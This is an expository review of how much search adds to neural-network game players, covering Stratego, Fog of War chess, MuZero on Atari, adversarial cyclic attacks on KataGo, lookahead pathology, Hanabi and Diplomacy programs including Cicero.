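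Superhuman play is possible without search in some games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used similar methods to train a network for an online strategy game in which players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. Without search, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Turns last half a second, which leaves people little time to think ahead, and the experiment did not measure how much search would have added.

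### Barrage Stratego and dou dizhu

Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with only eight pieces per side, allowed a rare test of a policy with and without search against the same human. Sokota and colleagues had not finished training the belief network when the matches began, so a version of Ataraxos for this game first played without search.

| Version | Opponent and world ranking | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score |
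|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Axel Hangg (4th) | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Network alone | Sébastien Crot (3rd) | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Network alone | Pim Niemeijer (1st) | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer (1st) | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The network beat all three champions without search. Adding search raised the score against Niemeijer by 12 percentage points, or about 88 Elo points. Sokota and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, but with 50 games in each match, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The order of the matches may also have reduced the measured gain, because Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same setup network and a similar style of play by the second match.

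Computer matches in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, provide firmer evidence. One player, the landlord, plays against two cooperating peasants who cannot see each other's cards. Sokota and colleagues had the programs play thousands of deals twice, swapping roles the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. The scores below are averages per deal, with standard errors.

| Opponent | Network alone | With search |
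|---|---|---|
| PerfectDou, the previous best program | 0.152 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.015 |
| DouZero, an earlier program | 0.286 ± 0.004 | 0.350 ± 0.016 |
| Ataraxos's own network | | 0.107 ± 0.012 |

Search clearly helped, raising the margin by about 31% against PerfectDou and 22% against DouZero, but the network was already winning without it. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants, but the evidence is weak because only the games against DouZero show a clear difference between the roles. Against Ataraxos's own network, search improved the peasants' result by 0.120 and the landlord's by 0.095, each with a standard error of about 0.037. The same method also improved scores in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game.

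### How Obscuro searches

Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm built for Fog of War chess, has no policy network and computes its strategy during the game. It keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations. In a sample of games, the list averaged about 17,000 positions. A similar list would be far too long in Stratego, so Ataraxos draws samples from a belief network instead.

Before each move, Obscuro adds a few hundred positions from the list to the part of its previous search tree that is still relevant. It leaves out positions that each player has ruled out and knows the other has ruled out. This keeps the tree small while still allowing for what the opponent might believe, so Obscuro can bluff. As with unsafe subgame solving in poker, the new strategy is not guaranteed to be better than the previous one, because an omitted position might affect the decision.

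Obscuro then solves the game in the tree with a form of regret minimization while adding new positions to the tree. The chess engine Stockfish 14, which assumes both players can see the whole board, evaluates each new position. Finally, Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and randomizes between them only when its strategy appears safe. In five seconds, it builds a tree of about a million positions that extends 10.7 single moves ahead on average.

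### Returns to thinking time

Obscuro depends on search, so nobody can measure how strong it is without search. Zhang and Sandholm instead played versions with different thinking times against each other in matches of 10,000 games. Converting the scores to Elo gives the gain from each doubling of thinking time.

| Longer time per move | Shorter time per move | Score of the slower version | Elo gain |
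|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 1/16 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 1/8 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 1/4 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 1/2 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 1 second | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 seconds | 8 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

The eight doublings add about 240 points in total for 256 times as much search. KataGo gained about as much in Go from a single doubling in its steepest range. The random error on each gain is about 6 points, so the fall from 45 points to 16 is real. But the last three gains are nearly equal, so the returns may have levelled off rather than kept shrinking towards zero.

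Luck makes all these numbers smaller than they would be in ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm describe Fog of War chess as highly volatile, with most games ending after one side loses material to a piece it could not see. They attribute this to the calculated risks that good play requires. But the game was equally volatile at every thinking time, so luck alone does not explain why later doublings helped less.

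### Evaluation and the final choice of move

Other changes to Obscuro affected its strength as much as searching for much longer. In one test, Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude formula based only on the pieces on the board and the number of squares each player could see. At five seconds per move, normal Obscuro scored 81.9% against this version, a difference of 262 points. Stockfish's evaluation therefore helped slightly more than having 256 times as much thinking time.

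The crude version still scored 55.0% over 10,000 games against the best earlier program, which Zhang and Sandholm built in 2021. Better search can thus make up for a very poor evaluation, at least against that opponent. The normal version of Obscuro also relies on the knowledge in Stockfish's neural network, so Zhang and Sandholm overstate the case when they say that it demonstrates the power of search alone because it ran on an ordinary six-core desktop computer.

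They also tested Obscuro with individual parts of the search switched off. Removing the limits on random choice of moves had the largest effect. Normal Obscuro scored 70.2% against the altered version, a lead of 149 Elo points, compared with the 103 points gained by extending the search from half a second to 16 seconds. Libratus's blueprint also did better in tests without its least likely actions, so in both programs some of the improvement came from how they used a strategy they had already computed. Optimising more of the player's own possible situations, instead of keeping their earlier strategies fixed, added 56 points. Two smaller changes, to how the tree grows and how the search weights the opponent's possible situations, added about 23 points each.

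Obscuro first won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked human 16–4, a lead of 241 Elo points, in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Obscuro was probably the stronger player, but with only twenty games, its true expected score could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The time limit allowed around five seconds per move in a game of average length. If the gains in the table carried over to human opponents, cutting that to 1/16 of a second would lower Obscuro's rating by about 210 points and leave it roughly level with the best human.

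## Atari and adversarial Go: where more search helped little

In Stratego and Fog of War chess, the gain from search depended heavily on what guided it. Research on Atari video games and Go tests this more directly. In Atari, DeepMind's MuZero has to search with a simulator it learned from experience. In Go, researchers trained programs to attack a weakness in KataGo's network, then gave KataGo more and more search to defend itself.

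### Searching with a learned simulator

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game for the position after each move, the list of legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) present in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces them inside the search tree with a neural network. The network consists of three functions:

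- The *representation function* h turns the observations so far, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

In symbols, with observations o, actions a, rewards r, policies p and values v,

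s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To look two actions ahead, MuZero runs h once and g twice, then uses f to evaluate the result. The tree search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's. During training, the program follows a recorded game for five steps and adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the actual rewards, the later results and the move probabilities from its own search. The simulator only has to predict the quantities that the search uses, so the hidden state need not resemble the board or the screen.

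### More simulations in Go and in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues took fully trained networks and varied the amount of search during play. For Atari, they averaged scores over 57 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%.

| | Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per search in training | 800 (about 0.1 seconds) | 50 |
| Range where more search helped | Up to 10 seconds, or roughly 80,000 simulations | Up to about 100 simulations |
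| Effect of still larger searches | Not tested | Level, then a slight decline |
| Comparison | As strong as AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules | Good play even with the policy alone |

In Go, the learned simulator still worked well in searches about 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari, the average score rose only slightly with search and stopped improving at twice the amount used in training. MuZero was still the best Atari program of its time, with a median score of 2,041%, but its policy accounted for most of that strength.

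Search mattered much more while MuZero was learning. In Ms. Pacman, networks trained with more simulations per move learned faster and reached much higher scores, even though all of them played with 50 simulations in the final test.

### What planning contributed, task by task

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses of search in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man with changeable mazes called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three tasks in which the program controls a simulated body. They then removed search from one part of the process at a time. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

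| Search in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead only, to set the learning targets | No | 46.7% |
| Full search to set the learning targets | No | 68.5% |
| Full search to choose actions | No | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | No | 90.3% |
| Full search for both | Yes | 100% |

Training-time search raised the median by about 44 percentage points, and test-time search added about 10. Only 9 by 9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the program swings up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from test-time search.

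Larger searches did not increase the gain. Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained programs up to 625 simulations on the seven tasks other than Go, compared with 10 to 50 in training. The median score was 4.7 points lower than the normal program's. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, Minipacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no overall effect.

### Why Atari gained less than Go

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's simulator is less accurate in Atari than in Go. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of error in the Atari game Breakout and two simple control tasks. It compared the rewards the simulator predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The errors grew with the length of the sequence and were largest for actions that MuZero rarely took. To improve on the current policy, a search has to try such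 actions and so rely on the simulator's least accurate predictions.

He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the simulator to isolate the simulator's contribution. Search then improved on the policy in both control tasks but not in Breakout. When they also removed the policy's guidance, search failed completely in Breakout and in one of the control tasks. MuZero's normal search beat the policy in all three tasks, so some of its benefit probably comes from the value network. In robotics too, accurate models of complex or random systems are often difficult to learn, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

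But simulator errors cannot be the only reason search helped so little. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned simulator with the real game, searches of 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points over the normal program. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain was unfair, because searching in the real game used information that the player cannot observe, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

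Another reason is that many of these tasks may need little planning. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that popular test environments, even some that seem to require reasoning, may not fully test it. The timing of Atari games also limits how far ahead search can look. MuZero chooses an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so a sequence of 30 actions covers only two seconds of play, and anything later depends on the value estimate. A good policy can learn to dodge a ghost or return a ball without comparing possible futures, and MuZero's policy had already learned from millions of searches.

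Some games also left no room for improvement. MuZero scored 21 in Pong, 100 in Boxing and 864 in Breakout, the highest scores these games allow. A score limit can't explain the result in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0 and human testers averaged 4,753. The first reward in that game comes after a long series of precise moves. MuZero probably never learned to predict that reward, so its search couldn't identify the moves that lead to it.

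### Search in unfamiliar situations

Hamrick and colleagues tested search in unfamiliar situations, where it would help most if it worked out good moves from first principles. They trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then moved them to new ones. With the learned simulator, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the real game as the simulator, search helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

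In that last test the simulator was exact, so the decline must come from the policy and the value estimate. Hamrick and colleagues showed the problem more clearly by replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy. In Sokoban, five steps of this search try each of the five possible actions once, and the agent then picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than playing the policy's choice, even with the real game as the simulator. Their explanation is that the value estimate is least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes, because the resulting positions are rare in training. Breadth-first search evaluates those positions anyway, so it favors the actions whose values are overestimated the most.

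### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go and was trained far more than these MuZero programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* looked for errors that KataGo's search would not correct. Its *adversary*, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

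The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won almost every game against KataGo's network without search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 simulations per move, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more. Passing was clearly a mistake once the search reached the end of the game.

The researchers then prohibited early passing and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. In Go, a group of connected stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. In typical losses, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move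 before the capture. A human amateur can easily avoid losing the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

This *cyclic* attack survived very large searches:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It is otherwise a weak Go player, and on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat KataGo running 100,000 simulations per move.

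More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but each doubling added little. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, a gain of about 460 Elo points for KataGo. That took more than 11 doublings of search, so each one added about 40 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 50, because few games were played at the largest search. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo gained over 200 points from each doubling between 512 and 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations also take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

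### Why the search keeps the network's blind spot

Averaging many value estimates cancels out errors, as Silver and colleagues argued for AlphaZero, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two positions have correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error with variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the evaluations' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging 10,000 evaluations reduces the typical error to 1% of its original size, but if ρ is 0.5, no amount of search reduces it below about 71%. In the cyclic attack, almost every position the search reaches still contains the ring, and the network overrates the ring's safety in all of them, so the average overrates it too.

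The search can correct the error by reaching the capture, where the loss is plain, but the policy makes this unlikely. When all moves seem equally good, MCTS divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. If the capture takes eight moves and the policy gives each of them 10%, only about one simulation in 100 million would follow the whole line. The 10% is invented, but eight moves is realistic. In 25 games that KataGo lost while using 10 million simulations, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after its last chance to win.

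The researchers also tested how much search it takes to fix individual mistakes. They took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. KataGo found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 simulations, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. Later training against stronger searches led the adversary to set deeper traps. In five positions from games KataGo lost to the adversary while using a million simulations, KataGo did not find a correct move even with a billion.

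### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Since more search was not a practical defence, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three changes to training. KataGo's developers had already made the first, which was to start a small share of practice games from cyclic positions. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training a KataGo network to resist it. For the third, they trained a vision transformer from scratch. They then trained a new adversary against each of the three resulting systems.

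| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | | 78% |

All of these adversaries won with new versions of the cyclic attack. The defended networks could reliably beat the adversaries they had trained against, but small changes in the shape or size of the ring fooled them again. In the first three rows, each doubling of KataGo's search was worth about 30 to 70 Elo points, close to the rate for the original network. The transformer result also suggests that design alone will not protect KataGo's newer transformer networks from the attack.

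Search was more useful against some other attacks. One adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting KataGo to give away two stones, but it did much less well against larger searches. Another used a more elaborate cyclic attack on the network from the nine-round defence, and won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Whether search repairs a weakness therefore depends on how soon the damage appears and how easily the search reaches it. The network from the nine-round defence was also weaker in normal play, losing 66% of its games against the original network.

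### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Extra search never made KataGo easier to beat, but in some games deeper search leads to worse decisions. Researchers first found this effect, called *lookahead pathology*, in artificial games in the 1980s.

Suppose a program must choose between a winning move and a losing one, and its evaluation labels every position as won or lost, with a 10% chance of error each time. If it evaluates the positions right after the two moves and picks at random when the labels match, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. If it searches one move further, the opponent has 30 possible replies to each move. After the winning move, every reply loses for the opponent, but the program labels the move as winning only if it evaluates all 30 resulting positions correctly, which happens 4% of the time. After the losing move, the opponent has one winning reply, and the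 program nearly always labels the move as losing. Both moves now usually look bad, so the program chooses correctly only 52% of the time.

Minimax causes this because it selects the most extreme evaluation, which is often the most mistaken one. The same can happen when an imperfect *verifier* (a program, model or person that judges answers) picks the best of many answers from a language model. The example also assumes that errors in neighbouring positions are independent. Shared errors caused KataGo's problem, but they would help in this example, because 30 similar replies would not give 30 separate chances of a mistake.

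*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a 1985 paper that went online much later, discusses another proposed reason why deeper search can make decisions worse, which is that wins appear only at the very end of the game. Abramson ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made decisions worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various depths.

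MCTS averages values instead of taking the extreme, but more search can still make its decisions worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested UCT, a common form of MCTS that has no policy network, on artificial games. They could set how unforgiving each game was through the *critical rate* γ, the probability that a move other than the one guaranteed good move throws away a won position. They ran 500 games for each setting, with searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. At γ = 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions under every setting they report. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many possible moves and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

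They also prove that with γ = 1, a search of N simulations can get worse even if its evaluation of every position is perfect, provided that the exploration constant c is at least

√(N³ / (2 log N)).

Such a search spreads its simulations evenly over the tree. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions is almost the same after a good first move as after a bad one. With two moves per position, this share alternates between two thirds and one third from one level to the next in both cases. The averages therefore no longer indicate which first move is better. Spreading 1,000 simulations this evenly would require an extreme c of about 8,500, but the experiments showed the effect at much lower values.

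The policy in AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo protects against this kind of failure by keeping the search from spreading evenly. Breadth-first search did badly in Sokoban partly because it had no such guidance. But the policy also steers KataGo's search away from the moves that would expose the cyclic attack, so weakening its guidance would solve that problem but risk spreading the search too evenly. Search can also backfire for reasons specific to hidden-information games, as unsafe subgame solving did in poker and unregularised search did in Stratego.

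For ordinary board games, the evidence still favours deeper search. *Research Re* (2024), a 1996 thesis on game-tree search put online much later, cites several studies that found a strong link between deeper search and better play. It adds that minimax requires a strong correlation between the value of a position and the values of the positions that follow it. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, which would put them in the dangerous range. They did not show that MCTS gets worse with more search in real chess, and Braun's chess network kept improving up to 100,000 searches per move. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against the amount of search in each new application before relying on more search.

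## Hanabi and Diplomacy: search when other players must be predicted

In Hanabi and Diplomacy, a program that looks ahead has to predict what the other players will actually do, because it depends on their help. All players in the card game Hanabi form one team, and the seven players in the board game Diplomacy compete but can rarely win without allies. A Go program can simply assume that its opponent will find the best reply, and it loses little if the opponent plays something worse.

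*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) explains that players in a two-player zero-sum game can follow different equilibria without either being worse off. In a team game, however, the value of a policy depends on the teammates' policies, so players who follow different equilibria can do badly, as in the three-player game of heads and tails.

### Searching on top of a convention in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour and each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. Hints are scarce, so good teams agree in advance on what each action will signal.

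In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) add search to such an agreement, which they call the blueprint. In the simplest version, only one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. The searching player keeps a list of all the hands that player might hold. When a teammate acts, the player removes every hand that would have led the teammate to act differently under the blueprint. For each possible action, the player then samples hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game, with everyone following the blueprint afterwards. The player departs from the blueprint only if another action scores at least 0.05 points more on average than the blueprint's action.

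This no longer works if two players search independently. Suppose Anna's search leads her to discard a card when, under the blueprint, she would have given Ben a hint. If Ben assumes that Anna followed the blueprint, he may rule out the hand he actually holds, and his own search then starts from false beliefs. Lerer and colleagues found that teams played poorly when players searched independently.

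Their joint search avoids the problem by having Ben rerun Anna's search with the same random numbers. Ben cannot see his own cards, as Anna could, so he has to repeat the search for every hand he might hold, which can mean nearly 10 million cases. The players therefore agree on a limit to the number of cases. They can also postpone the rerun until later hints have reduced that number, and a player with a rerun still to do follows the blueprint. With a limit of 10,000 cases, the team could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one of two players searches.

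The table gives average scores in the two-player game, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Blueprint | Origin | No search | One player searches | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| CloneBot | Network imitating SmartBot with search | 23.32 (40.6%) | 24.37 (64.6%) | |
| DQN | Network trained by self-play | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
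| SAD | Network trained by self-play, the previous best | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

In Hanabi, when one player searched, the hand-written SmartBot overtook SAD, the best learned policy of the time, playing without search. Search recovered 61% of the points SmartBot had been losing and 49% of those SAD had been losing. Having all players search jointly added much less and took far more computation. For SmartBot, it added another 0.25 points but raised the number of simulated games per real game from about 150,000 to 52 million.

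Playing without search, the CloneBot network kept about a quarter of the gain that search gave SmartBot. Its score rose another 1.05 points when one player searched on top of it.

Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than

2TΔ|A| / √N,

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible rewards, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per decision. This is a weak guarantee in practice. With 60 turns, 20 actions, a reward range of only 1 and 10,000 simulations, it allows a loss of 24 of the 25 points. The measured scores are much better evidence that search is safe here.

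*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that its more powerful search barely improved on the earlier method in normal Hanabi, and gives as the likely reason that the blueprint was already strong, leaving little to gain. The new search did significantly better in a harder version with fewer hints. But it retrains the network during play, so these gains did not come from search with fixed weights.

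### Ataraxos with one or more searching players

Ataraxos also plays Hanabi, using the same kind of search as in Stratego, with 10,000 simulated games per decision. Sokota and colleagues varied how many of the players searched and ran 10,000 games for each combination.

| Players | None search | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Perfect games, none to all searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
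| 2 | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.65 | | | | 70% to 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.78 | 24.84 | 24.86 | | | 78% to 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.68 | 24.78 | 24.82 | 24.85 | | 69% to 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.01 | 24.21 | 24.34 | 24.39 | 24.41 | 27% to 58% |

Letting one player search produces more than half of the gain in every version of the game, and each additional searching player adds less. The fifth adds 0.02 points, which could be chance. Search helps most with five players, where the network alone is weakest. Some shuffles of the deck make 25 points impossible, so the teams are closer to the best possible play than their distance from 25 suggests.

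A hand-written program, WTFWThat, had already beaten these scores with four and five players, although Sokota and colleagues describe them as a new state of the art for every number of players. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists scores of 24.96 with four players and 24.94 with five for WTFWThat with search by the method of Lerer and colleagues. WTFWThat uses a code that packs instructions for all teammates into one hint. Each teammate can see the others' cards, so they can work out the others' instructions and deduce their own. In these games, a better convention raised scores more than Ataraxos's training and search together.

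### One-step search in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and attacks often fail without such support. In the *no-press* version players cannot talk, so they can signal cooperation only through their orders.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a blueprint network to imitate people in 46,148 online games. Their program, SearchBot, adds a one-turn search to the blueprint. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with several units has too many combinations of orders to examine. SearchBot keeps only the combinations the blueprint rates most likely, usually five times as many as the player has units. It estimates the result of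 each combination by letting the blueprint play two or three more rounds of movement and then applying a value network. It uses regret minimization, the method behind the poker programs, to find an approximate equilibrium among the players' remaining options. The search took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

In the tests below, one player faces six copies of a program. A score of 14.3%, or one seventh, means the player does as well as each copy. DipNet is an earlier network trained by imitation, and DipNet RL is a version trained further by reinforcement learning.

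| Test | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Program's score against six copies of DipNet | 20.2% | 51.1% |
| Program's score against six copies of DipNet RL | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Program's score against six copies of the other version | 0.9% | 52.7% |
| Human expert's score against six copies of the program | 22.5% | 5.7% |

The last row comes from two leading players at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, who played 35 games against each program and tried to find its weaknesses. They could exploit the program without search. SearchBot, which adds search to it, beat them even though they faced it last and should have benefited from practice.

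Gray and colleagues also tested BRBot, a simpler search that picks the best reply on the assumption that everyone else follows the blueprint. Lerer and colleagues made the same assumption in Hanabi, where the team had agreed to it. BRBot scored 69.3% against six blueprints, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots, because its advantage depended on opponents behaving exactly as predicted.

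In 116 anonymous online games against people, SearchBot scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues give no comparable score for the blueprint, so these games do not show how much search added.

### Keeping search close to human play

SearchBot's results show that search can work with people without an explicit penalty for unusual moves. SearchBot considered only orders that its model of human play rated as likely. Programs that learned through unrestricted self-play did worse. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, which trained without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it played poorly in the seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself, because it had learned conventions that its potential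 allies did not share.

SearchBot also predicted human moves poorly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that equilibrium search matched people's orders much less often than plain imitation did. People do not play the equilibrium that the search computes, so a program that plans as if they did may choose orders that need support other players don't give.

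Their remedy, piKL, assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. Player i's policy πᵢ maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ), with D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)).

Here uᵢ is the expected score given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is the policy learned from human games. D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant λ sets the price of departing from human play. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy is

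πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected score after action a. Ataraxos's search rule has the same form, with its own network in place of the human model.

Suppose that in some position people support an ally 80% of the time and attack them 20% of the time, and that attacking is worth 0.02 more than supporting, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1.

| λ | Probability of attacking |
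|---|---|
| Very large | 20% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 65% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation networks. Small advantages hardly affect the policy at this setting, so most of the improvement probably came from avoiding blunders. If an order lowers the expected score by 0.2, piKL cuts its odds by 86%. At λ = 0.001, piKL scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and also predicted people better.

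Jacob and colleagues then filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. The imitation network had an average score of 7.9%. Adding unpenalised search to the same network raised this to 31.3%, and piKL averaged 32.9%. The last two scores each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so piKL's lead could be chance, but the gain from search is clear. SearchBot, which used a similar search with older networks, averaged 13.4%, so better networks also mattered greatly.

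In chess and Go, a little search made imitation networks more human-like as well as stronger. A chess network trained on the games of players rated around 1900 predicted their moves 53.2% of the time. Adding 50 MCTS simulations raised this to 54.3%, but accuracy fell to 52.4% when the search gave less weight to the network's predictions. Strong human players look ahead, so a model that doesn't will miss some of their moves.

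### Cicero: choosing orders and steering messages

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, a Meta program that plays this version by combining a language model with a form of piKL.

Cicero first uses an imitation model to estimate each player's likely orders from the board and the conversation so far. Planning then adjusts these estimates according to what would benefit each player. If England promises to withdraw, the imitation model makes a withdrawal more likely, but planning can still predict an attack if attacking pays. Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising

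u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Under this rule, an order that people would choose 1% of the time must be worth about 0.012 more than one they would choose 60% of the time for Cicero to choose it. This penalty is smaller than the one Cicero uses to predict other players, so its own orders can depart more freely from common human choices.

Cicero also bases its messages on the orders it has chosen. For each recipient, it forms an *intent*, which consists of the orders it plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient to give, chosen from those the recipient might plausibly accept. A dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message that fits the intent. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

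Separate filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and another filter rejects messages that contradict the intent. A further filter uses planning again, to estimate how a message would change the recipient's behaviour. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), this filter compares eight candidate messages in sensitive situations and discards the worst three. This is meant to stop Cicero from, for example, telling a neighbour about a planned attack.

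Cicero played 40 games in an online league from August to October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that a program was playing. It scored 25.8% and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this with its opponents' average of 12.4%, but that figure adds no information because it follows from Cicero's own score: six opponents shared the remaining 74.2%. The paper's main text gives no margin of error. If Cicero's results varied as much from game to game as SearchBot's, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 36%, so Cicero was probably better than the average player, but how much better is uncertain.

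Bakhtin and colleagues tested Cicero's dialogue model with and without intents. Experts rated messages in 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with Cicero's plan when the model received the intent, compared with 83% when it received only the game state and the conversation. Intents also raised the share rated high quality from 29% to 37%. These ratings show that planning improved the messages, but they don't measure how many points planning added.

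The main text of the Cicero paper reports no games in which Cicero played without planning. Search more than doubled the blueprint's score against DipNet in no-press Diplomacy, so search probably helped Cicero substantially too, though persuasive messages may have earned some of the same points. Planning also shaped Cicero's value estimates during self-play training, so switching it off during play would measure only part of its contribution. A version of Cicero that took its orders and intents directly from the imitation model, with the same dialogue model and nonsense filters, would have given a first estimate of how much planning added.

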